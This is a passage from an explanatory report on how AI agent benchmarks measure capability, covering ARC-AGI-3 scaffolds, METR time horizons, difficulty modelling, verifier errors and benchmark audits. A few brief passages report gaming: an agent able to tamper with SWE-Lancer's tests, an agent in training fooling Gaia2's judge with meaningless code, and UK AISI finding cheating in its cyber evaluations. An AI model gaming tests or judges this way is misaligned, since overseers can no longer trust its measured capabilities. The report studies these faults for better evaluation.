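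| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score required a provider adapter. Many cheaper models still score far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

The last column matters a lot. At launch, the foundation ran every model in the same minimal scaffold, without tools. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained how this scaffold had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, much as Gaia2's does, and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The agent could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised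 the old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Provider Adapter works in the same way. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold, depending on its reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% at every setting with the adapter. With the adapter and maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. So GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules, and most of the points it lost with the standard scaffold were lost because it failed to carry its conclusions from one move to the next. The foundation argues that a generally intelligent agent should manage with its own visible notes. Testing agents this way is reasonable, but it measures note-taking as well as learning.

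Neither of these scaffolds contains any strategy for the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Other scaffolds were built for the games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. They reached 99% with Claude models on the 25 public games.

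That result is impressive, but it isn't comparable with the scores in the table, which come from 55 harder games that the foundation doesn't publish. When a game scored below 80%, the researchers also reran it with another model and kept the better result. Even a replay of recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games.

### A failure to learn, or a failure to remember

In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common problems. Most often, the models identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes passed a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character.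 It never found the real rule, which the second level required.

The two models had similarly low scores but behaved differently. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept returning to others, and it rarely turned any of them into a plan.

OpenAI's experiment casts doubt on part of this diagnosis. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move has to reinterpret the game each time, which could easily look like an inability to commit to a theory. OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 had the same problem. But GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had also looked like a failure to learn until OpenAI changed the scaffold.

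### Twelve hours of feedback

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July, measures how agents learn from feedback on tasks that run for at least twelve hours and take human experts an average of 57 hours. There are 134 tasks in six families:

- scientific problems and machine learning (39)
- systems and software engineering (36)
- combinatorial optimisation, such as scheduling problems with too many possible solutions to check (19)
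- professional knowledge work (19)
- formal mathematics (13)
- games and simulators (8)

The agent gets feedback by running its own tests, as often as it likes, and by submitting work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The evaluators also score the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results. These scores show how much the agent improves during the run, which a final score can't. If two agents both finish with 50 points, but one had 45 after the first hour and the other had only 10, the second improved far more over the rest of the run.

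Five models made three twelve-hour runs on every task. On single tasks, progress was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half of that, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. With a ceiling of 60, a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of two hours and $\beta = 1$, an agent would have 30 points after two hours, 45 after six and 51 after twelve.

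The curve fits closely, with $R^2$ (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.997 for every model. Some of that closeness comes from the method, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well. The forecasts are stronger evidence than the close fit, because curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest with a typical error below one point. But they predict the average across tasks, and would be of little use for predicting whether an agent is about to make a breakthrough on a particular task.

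A rising best score alone doesn't prove that an agent is learning, since independent guesses made all day would also raise it. ByteDance's researchers therefore compared continuous runs with repeated fresh starts. The continuous runs did better, so the agents were using what they had learned. A longer context window also helped agents retain their experience. But in Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer window, so the benefit evidently depends on the model, the task or both.

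## How tasks are ordered by difficulty

A task that takes people minutes can be harder for an agent than one that takes people all day. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's short games. That same month, METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a professional twelve hours.

Task difficulty affects comparisons between capabilities. If an agent scores 80% on search and 50% on adaptability, it may be worse at adapting, or the adaptability tasks may be harder. Evaluators have five main ways to order tasks by difficulty: the task author's judgement, the structure of the task, the success rate of a baseline agent, the time a skilled person needs, and a statistical model fitted to the results of many agents.

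### Levels chosen by the author

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of Gaia2, has 466 questions that require browsing, reading files or calculating. Each question's writer recorded the steps and tools needed to answer it, and the researchers used these notes to define three levels of difficulty. A level 1 question generally takes at most five steps and one tool, and a level 2 question takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 has no limit on steps or tools. These are guidelines, so a question with few steps but awkward web pages can still go into level 3.

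People correctly answered 94% of the level 1 questions and 87% of the level 3 questions. GPT-4, with plugins that a person chose, scored 30% on level 1 and zero on level 3. The levels therefore ordered the questions sensibly for the agents of 2023, even though people found all three levels almost equally manageable.

The weakness of this method is that the notes describe one person's route with one set of tools. An agent that can run code may replace eight lookups with a single script, so a level can become outdated without any change to the question. Authors also differ in what they count. ProEvolve's easy, medium and hard labels, for example, mostly reflect how many requests a customer makes. (The five levels that Ritchie and colleagues proposed rank abilities, so they don't say how hard a given task is.)

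### Counting steps, tools and dependencies

Structural counts leave less to the author's judgement. Before any agent runs, a program can count the tool calls in a reference solution, count the different tools used, or measure the longest chain of calls in which each depends on the one before.

But long tasks often differ from short ones in other ways. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCE-Bench* that the phone-support tasks in τ²-Bench average about 60 steps, compared with 27 for the retail tasks. Three models scored 34–49% on phone support and 74–79% on retail. The phone tasks also involve guiding a customer through changes on a device, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

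AgentCE-Bench tries to vary the two separately. Each task is a timetable or plan with 35 slots, some of them empty. In the course-scheduling version, the agent must fill the empty slots from lists of 25 courses. Each slot has its own rules, such as a maximum price, and the whole timetable has others, such as a limit on total cost. Only one combination of courses satisfies all the rules.

The first control is the number of hidden slots, which the agent has to fill. The second is the number of decoys, which are courses that satisfy the rules for their slot but break a rule for the whole timetable. Decoys require the agent to consider how its choices fit together, whereas without them it only has to filter the courses for each slot separately.

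Both controls worked as intended on three models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. With no decoys, the number of steps rose steadily as the researchers hid more slots. With 15 slots hidden, scores fell as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25.

The controls are less independent than they look, though. In one published example, the researchers spread 15 decoys over four slots, in groups of 7, 5, 2 and 1. Each slot also has its correct course, so the number of combinations that pass the local rules is

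$$8 \times 6 \times 3 \times 2 = 288.$$

If all 15 decoys had been in one slot, there would have been only 16 combinations. Puzzles with the same number of decoys can therefore be very different, and hiding more slots creates more places to put decoys.

Yang and colleagues ran 13 open models on 324 tasks across six subjects, including meal planning and choosing PC parts. The table shows some of the results.

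| Model | Average steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 284 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 145 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 175 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 234 | 84.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 436 | 58.6% |

On the same tasks, MiniMax M2.5 took two and a half times as many steps as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen and solved fewer. A step count from an agent's trajectory therefore reflects the agent's efficiency as well as the task, so a measure of the task alone has to come from a reference solution.

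Yang and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random, at rates of 10% and 30%. Scores fell at both rates, and they report the largest drops on tasks with many slots and decoys. They tested only one model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, on course scheduling. Course scheduling has only one task for each combination of slots and decoys, so the overall decline is more convincing than the differences between combinations.

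The agent should have had enough steps to simply retry failed calls. This model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark. If 30% of calls fail and the agent repeats each one until it works, it needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as many calls, or about 223, which is well under the limit of 600. Either the model handled the errors badly, or failed calls used up the limited number of queries and checks that the benchmark allows.

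### Many easy steps or one hard one

Small slips add up in AgentCE-Bench as they do in Gaia2's long execution scenarios. In the version without decoys, an agent that fills each of 20 slots correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, completes the task with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The twentieth slot is no harder than the first, but an agent would need to get each slot right about 99.5% of the time to finish 90% of twenty-slot tasks.

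A single choice among many decoys could also have a success rate of 36%, but a developer would treat the two problems differently. The agent with 20 slots needs to make fewer mistakes or check its work. If it corrected half its mistakes, its success rate would rise to $0.975^{20} \approx 60\%$. The agent facing the decoys may not know how to tell a good combination from a bad one, so working more carefully might not help.

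The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. An agent might misread the instructions in 5% of runs and fill every slot wrongly, but make no mistakes in the other runs. It would also get 95% of slots right on average, yet it would complete 95% of the tasks. Evaluators therefore can't predict success on a long task from an average error rate per step unless they know how the errors cluster.

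Evaluators can add identical steps to a task and measure how the success rate declines. If errors are independent, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with the number of steps. A steeper fall at the end would suggest that the agent finds later steps harder, perhaps because it has lost track of earlier ones.

### How often a baseline agent succeeds

An evaluator can run some agents and label the tasks they fail as hard, instead of analysing the tasks themselves. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for six environments, basing its difficulty labels on how far agents got and how often they succeeded completely. The benchmark tests whether agents learn from past failures, using 1,821 recorded runs with notes on what went wrong.

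| Environment | Average steps | Average progress | Complete successes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group travel planning | 6.5 | 94.9% | 41.8% | easy |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 44.2 | 52.5% | 17.1% | medium |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 106.8 | 50.6% | 13.9% | medium |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 82.9 | 29.7% | 8.4% | hard |
| Bundled web shopping | 6.0 | 24.2% | 0.3% | hard |
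| Jericho (text adventures) | 95.8 | 23.5% | 0.0% | hard |

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty here. Web shopping takes six steps and is hard, while BabyAI takes more than a hundred and is of medium difficulty. This is partly because a step in the shopping environment contains far more information than a move on BabyAI's grid.

The labels depend on which agents the researchers ran, and Huang and colleagues give no cut-offs. The runs came from several models in several scaffolds, and people stepped in to help when an agent stopped improving. A different mix could easily have given different rates. In a later experiment, Qwen3-32B won 4.9% of its BabyAI runs in a plain scaffold and 33.5% in one that manages memories of earlier runs. Those runs began partway through an episode, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the table, but the gap between the two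 scaffolds is as large as that between "medium" and "easy".

Labels of this kind also can't explain why agents fail. Jericho was labeled hard because agents fail at it, so saying that they fail because it is hard is circular.

An environment can have tasks that are easy to complete but mistakes that are hard to diagnose. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the steps where a recorded run had gone wrong and asked for the cause. On a scale from 0 to 1, its explanations scored an average of 0.74 for Jericho and 0.29 for travel planning. The researchers suggest that mistakes are subtler in easy environments. Ordering runs by how hard the tasks are to complete would put them in the wrong order for testing diagnosis.

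### The time a skilled person needs

METR orders tasks by how long they take people, so difficulty has a familiar unit and doesn't depend on any agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

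Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The slope $b$ sets how sharply that chance falls each time the task length doubles.

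Take an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7. For an 80% chance of success, the exponent has to satisfy

$$0.7\,(\log_2 8 - \log_2 t) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39,$$

so the task must be $1.39/0.7 \approx 2$ doublings shorter than 8 hours. The 80% horizon is about 2 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is only five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

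The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, as METR (2026) stressed in January. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

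METR also tries to distinguish a task's length from repetition. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals a new problem.

### How far to trust the latest horizons

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report put the 50% horizon of early 2026's public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. These estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't support estimates above 16 hours.

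METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal, who cites The Information, adds that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

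Human times are least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the test before the November update, had 228 tasks. Of the 31 that took at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five. In a March analysis, METR found that about 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

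Leaving out failed human attempts also lowers the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

The choice of tasks also has a large effect. When METR expanded its test in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7. Some successes also aren't genuine. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

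The curve can give an agent a shorter time horizon even when its results improve. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which kept it above 50% for longer. The 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect.

That quirk makes it harder to use horizons to study how errors compound. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. The success rate would then be $0.5^{t/h}$, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Metavert finds that it is between a quarter and a tenth. This could mean that some tasks are hard for reasons other than length. But METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent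 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, the 50% and 80% horizons of 12 and 1.5 hours would become 7.8 and 3 hours, close to the ratio Ord's model predicts. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which is better evidence against a constant rate because it doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

Human time also orders tasks by difficulty better within one kind of task than across several. The November update includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. An agent that can do a person's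 week of programming can evidently still struggle with a much shorter task of another kind.

### Estimating difficulty from many agents

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents at the same time. In its two-parameter form, the probability that agent $j$ solves task $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

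The agent's ability is $\theta_j$, the task's difficulty is $b_i$, and the task's discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the success rate rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values that best fit the full table of passes and failures, so a task that only strong agents solve gets a high difficulty.

When two tasks differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the agent. Suppose two tasks have the same difficulty but discriminations of 0.5 and 2.

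| Agent's ability relative to the tasks | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below | 38% | 12% |
| One unit above | 62% | 88% |

The second task is harder than the first for the weaker agent but easier for the stronger one. A simpler version, the Rasch model, avoids this reversal by giving every task the same discrimination. The order of difficulty is then the same for all agents in the model, even if it actually differs between them.

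Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared two of the orderings directly. They used a version of the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models, based on the results of 26 models, and plotted this difficulty against how long the task takes humans.

Over the whole range, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, so human time is a good guide to difficulty. But between 2 and 30 minutes, average difficulty barely changes. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Correcting for this affects GPT-4-era agents most and makes almost no difference for the strongest ones.

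Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a straight line did on all twelve measures, though for most individual models the improvement could be chance. It is also unclear whether longer tasks will follow the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear beyond the range of the data. They also cite studies, including one by METR on understanding videos, in which how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

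They also found that repeated runs of a task agree more often than its length, measured by how long it takes humans, would predict. If only length mattered and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Something other than length, such as the topic or a particular obstacle, usually decides whether an agent can do a task.

The main weakness of these models is that a task's difficulty still depends on which agents are in the table, as it does with a baseline agent, though a larger and more varied group makes the result less arbitrary. If no agent solves a task, the data show only that it is harder than the others, and its difficulty score depends on the model's assumptions. The score also does not indicate what makes a task hard.

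### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), introduced by Zhou and colleagues in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), is meant to supply that explanation. Its 18 scales rate what a task demands, covering abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has written criteria and examples for levels up to 5. A language model used these criteria to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

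An agent's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like a time horizon. Unlike in item response theory, the ratings come from the content of the task, so an evaluator can rate a new task before running any agent on it. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly, and were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

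With such scales, evaluators would no longer have to rank six-step web shopping and hundred-step BabyAI by a single measure of difficulty. Shopping might rate high on combining constraints and low on spatial reasoning, with the reverse for BabyAI.

The ratings are only as good as the criteria and the model that applies them. Demands also tend to rise together. Questions that need advanced knowledge often need hard reasoning too, so it is difficult to tell which demand caused a failure. Agent tasks are harder to rate than fixed questions because an agent can create new demands as it works. If it orders the wrong shoes, for example, it also has to return them. An evaluator could rate the reference solution, but that would leave out the ability to recover from mistakes.

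### One ability or several?

Capabilities with separate names may still vary together across agents. A model with one ability predicts every score from a single number for each agent and the difficulty of each task. Two agents with equal overall scores but different scores on individual capabilities would be evidence for more than one ability, provided the difference recurred on new tasks.

A single ability can explain some agent results quite well. Caciolai and colleagues tested seven models, and the same Gaia2 categories were easy or hard for all of them. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in every category except ambiguity, where it lost by three points, a gap that could be due to chance.

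The time category is an exception, because longer reasoning raised GPT-5's execution score but lowered its time score. A single ability can't explain both changes, since more of it would raise the chance of success on every task. The second factor seems to be mostly speed, judging by the rerun in the instant setting.

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) tested whether language models that answer questions have separable capabilities. It applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, to 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for most of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This supports distinguishing more than one capability, but far fewer than 27. The tasks were mostly short and text-based, so the result may not apply to agents that use tools. Nguyen and Fithian's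 analysis of METR's data doesn't settle whether agents have separable capabilities either, because it assumes a single ability and doesn't compare that assumption with a statistical model that has several.

Factor analysis needs many agents that differ in more than overall strength. A typical agent benchmark tests a dozen or so, often several sizes of the same model. In AgentCE-Bench, the largest Qwen model came first and the smallest came last in all six subjects. Any two scores would correlate strongly in such a group, even if they measured different things.

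The usual way of adding abilities to item response theory may also suit agents badly. It sums them, so a great strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. In many agent tasks, every part has to succeed. An agent that finds the right information 95% of the time but acts on time in only 10% of cases will complete about

$$0.95 \times 0.10 \approx 10\%$$

of the tasks that need both, if the two are independent. Better searching could add at most half a percentage point.

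Evaluators can get more useful variation by changing one thing at a time about the same agent, as Froger and colleagues did with reasoning effort. Running one model with different amounts of memory, thinking time or tool documentation would produce agents that differ in known ways. If more memory raised scores only on tasks that depend on earlier information, that would be good evidence that memory is a separate capability.

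## Checks on whether scores measure the named capability

Tests can separate one capability from another only if they measure those capabilities. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides this requirement into outcome validity and task validity. A test has outcome validity if the verifier passes all successful runs and no others. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested. For example, in an adaptability test where someone reschedules a call, the agent must move the call in the calendar. The test lacks outcome validity if the verifier passes an agent that never moved the call, and it lacks task validity if an agent can end up with the right calendar without noticing the change.

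### How verifier errors distort a score

Gaia2's structured verifier matched the human label on 98% of 450 runs, while a plain language-model judge matched it on 72%. Froger and colleagues also report precision and recall, which show the direction of the errors.

Precision, the share of passes that were genuine successes, was 99% for the structured verifier and 53% for the plain judge. Recall, the share of genuine successes that each one passed, was 95% for the structured verifier and 83% for the plain judge. These figures imply that about 31% of the 450 runs succeeded, and that the plain judge passed about a third of the failed runs while the structured verifier passed fewer than 1% of them.

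Let $s$ be an agent's true success rate, $f_+$ the share of failures that the verifier wrongly passes, and $f_-$ the share of successes that it wrongly fails. The measured score is then

$$m = s(1-f_-) + (1-s)f_+.$$

| True success rate | Score from structured verifier | Score from plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 30% | 29% | 48% |
| 60% | 57% | 63% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 83% |

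False passes distort low scores the most. With the plain judge, GPT-5's zero on time scenarios could have become about 33%, which would look like modest skill. The plain judge also halves the gap between any two agents, since $1-0.17-0.33=0.5$.

False failures matter more as agents improve. Froger and colleagues tuned their verifier's prompts for a Llama model. When they ran the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recall fell from 95% to 89%, so a perfect agent would score about six points lower with either of these models than with Llama. That difference hardly mattered when the best overall score was 42%, but it could now change which of two leading agents looks better if different teams tested them with different verifier models.

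The table uses the same verifier error rate for every category, but the real rates probably differ. A search run depends on a single free-text answer, so the language model judge has more influence there than in an execution run, which contains many exact identifiers. In search scenarios, an agent in training learned to fool the judge with meaningless code. The 450 labelled runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, apparently without training against the verifier, so the 98% figure may not hold for an agent trained against it.

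Froger and colleagues also altered reference solutions in ways that should either keep them correct or make them wrong, then checked whether the verdict changed accordingly. Such tests are quick to repeat, but they only catch errors that somebody anticipated. For AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of a separately written scoring program, which reproduced every result on whether an agent had reached its goal. A review against the task descriptions changed three verdicts about the evidence in agents' reports. When two programs agree, a coding mistake is unlikely, but both could use the same wrong definition of success, which human labels are more likely to reveal.

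### What the audits found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned their two definitions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They chose well-known benchmarks, so these proportions don't represent agent benchmarks in general. They also used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws.

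| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software) | The agent could tamper with the tests | A useless agent could score 100% |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counted as correctly refusing | A useless agent could score 38% |
| CVE-Bench (security) | Some checks accepted an attack that hadn't worked | Scores about 33 points too high |
| KernelBench (graphics-chip code) | Tests covered too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
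| WebArena (websites) | Lenient matching of answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Real websites had changed | Score 28 points too low |

The first two rows show what an agent without the relevant skill could score, while the others estimate how far results were off. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is therefore a reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't mean any published score was wrong by that much.

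The fault in τ-bench bears most directly on a named capability. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and an agent that returns empty replies passes them all. On the airline tasks, this agent beats one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Because it passes the same tasks every time, its pass^8 is also 38%. Anyone who saw only the scores might credit it with some knowledge of airline policy and perfect consistency.

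Gaia2's ambiguity scenarios avoid giving credit to an agent that does nothing, because they require a message to the user about the problem. Other benchmarks could check for this fault by running a do-nothing agent, which takes very little effort. This test would miss some other shortcuts, such as a script that replays recorded clicks on OSWorld.

OSWorld erred in the other direction because websites changed after its release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting loss at 28 points for one leading open-source agent, which equals the share of broken tasks ($13/46 \approx 28\%$). The loss would be that large only if the agent could otherwise have solved all 13.

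The checklist recommends freezing the environment at release and avoiding live websites. Dynamic sandboxes can follow this advice, because an evaluator can freeze a schedule of events as easily as an inbox. Unlike a website redesign, the mother's email in Gaia2's password task is part of the test, and an evaluator can reproduce it.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) examined both benchmark scores and how people run the benchmarks. They built shared software for running agents, partly to eliminate common implementation bugs, and used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but on Gaia2 it raised GPT-5's scores for search, execution and ambiguity. The effect of more reasoning evidently depends on the test, so a result from one benchmark only weakly supports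 a general claim.

Auditors in 2026 have looked more closely at how agents succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that cheats can satisfy the verifier without the skill the task is meant to require, so cheating can't be detected from the pass rate alone.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

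A capability score measures a model and its scaffold together. To test how much their scaffold affected scores, Froger and colleagues compared it with a version that allows several tool calls per step. The results for time scenarios, described earlier, barely changed. These are the pass@1 percentages for execution.

| | One call per step | Several calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.7 |
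| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 7.5 |

They conclude that the scaffold doesn't explain their findings, partly because the models kept the same ranking. The ranking did hold for execution, but on time scenarios Llama moved ahead of GPT-5 at low effort, 2.0% to 1.0%, which could easily be chance. Llama also lost almost half its execution score, which is harder to dismiss and suggests that a scaffold can make a weak model look much weaker even when it makes little difference to strong ones.

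The comparison also changed only how the agent calls tools. Other parts of a scaffold can matter far more. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved on ARC-AGI-3 when its scaffold kept its reasoning. UK AISI also found in 2026 that raising the usual compute caps changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

Using one scaffold for every model makes a comparison easier to interpret, but it may understate the abilities of models that the scaffold doesn't suit. If developers use their own scaffolds, the scores are closer to what a customer would get, but a gap between two agents may have little to do with the models. AGIBenchmark uses one scaffold for all 15 models, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this can't reveal the scaffold's effect. Measuring that effect requires running the same models in several scaffolds.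 If a model no longer scores poorly on memory with a scaffold that stores better notes, a developer should probably fix the scaffold before retraining the model.

### Reliability across repeated runs

The combined reliability score from Rabanser and colleagues brings together four properties that engineers of safety-critical systems usually separate:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result under identical conditions
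- robustness, or whether it copes gracefully when conditions get worse
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail

Repeated runs measure only consistency. Measuring robustness requires runs with and without a disturbance, measuring predictability requires the agent's own estimate of success, and measuring safety requires someone to judge the harm. A pass rate can't show how much harm a failure did. In ComplexMCP, for example, GPT-5.1's unliked post and Gemini 3 Flash's ticket for the wrong passenger each count as one failure.

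Even consistency takes more runs than most benchmarks make. AGIBenchmark makes only one run per task and condition, and Zhu and colleagues accept that it can't measure consistency. Gaia2 makes three. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, three runs will all have the same result with probability

$$2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25,$$

so a quarter of such tasks would look perfectly consistent. Putting observed success rates into Rabanser and colleagues' formula, $(2p-1)^2$, exaggerates consistency for the same reason. With $n$ runs, the result is too high by an average of

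$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}.$$

For the 50% task, the true value is 0, but the estimate would average 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten. An evaluator with a limited budget can save runs by stopping early on tasks where the estimate is already precise, and UK AISI has released a tool that does this.

Repetition can also magnify the verifier's mistakes. Suppose an agent is perfect, but the verifier wrongly fails 5% of successful runs at random. The agent's measured pass^8 would be only

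$$0.95^8 \approx 66\%.$$

False passes inflate pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three runs passes. If the plain judge from Gaia2 made its errors independently, an agent that always fails would appear to solve about $1-0.67^3 \approx 70\%$ of tasks. Some errors recur across runs because they come from the task itself, such as a faulty reference solution. These inflate the score less, but more runs won't reveal them.

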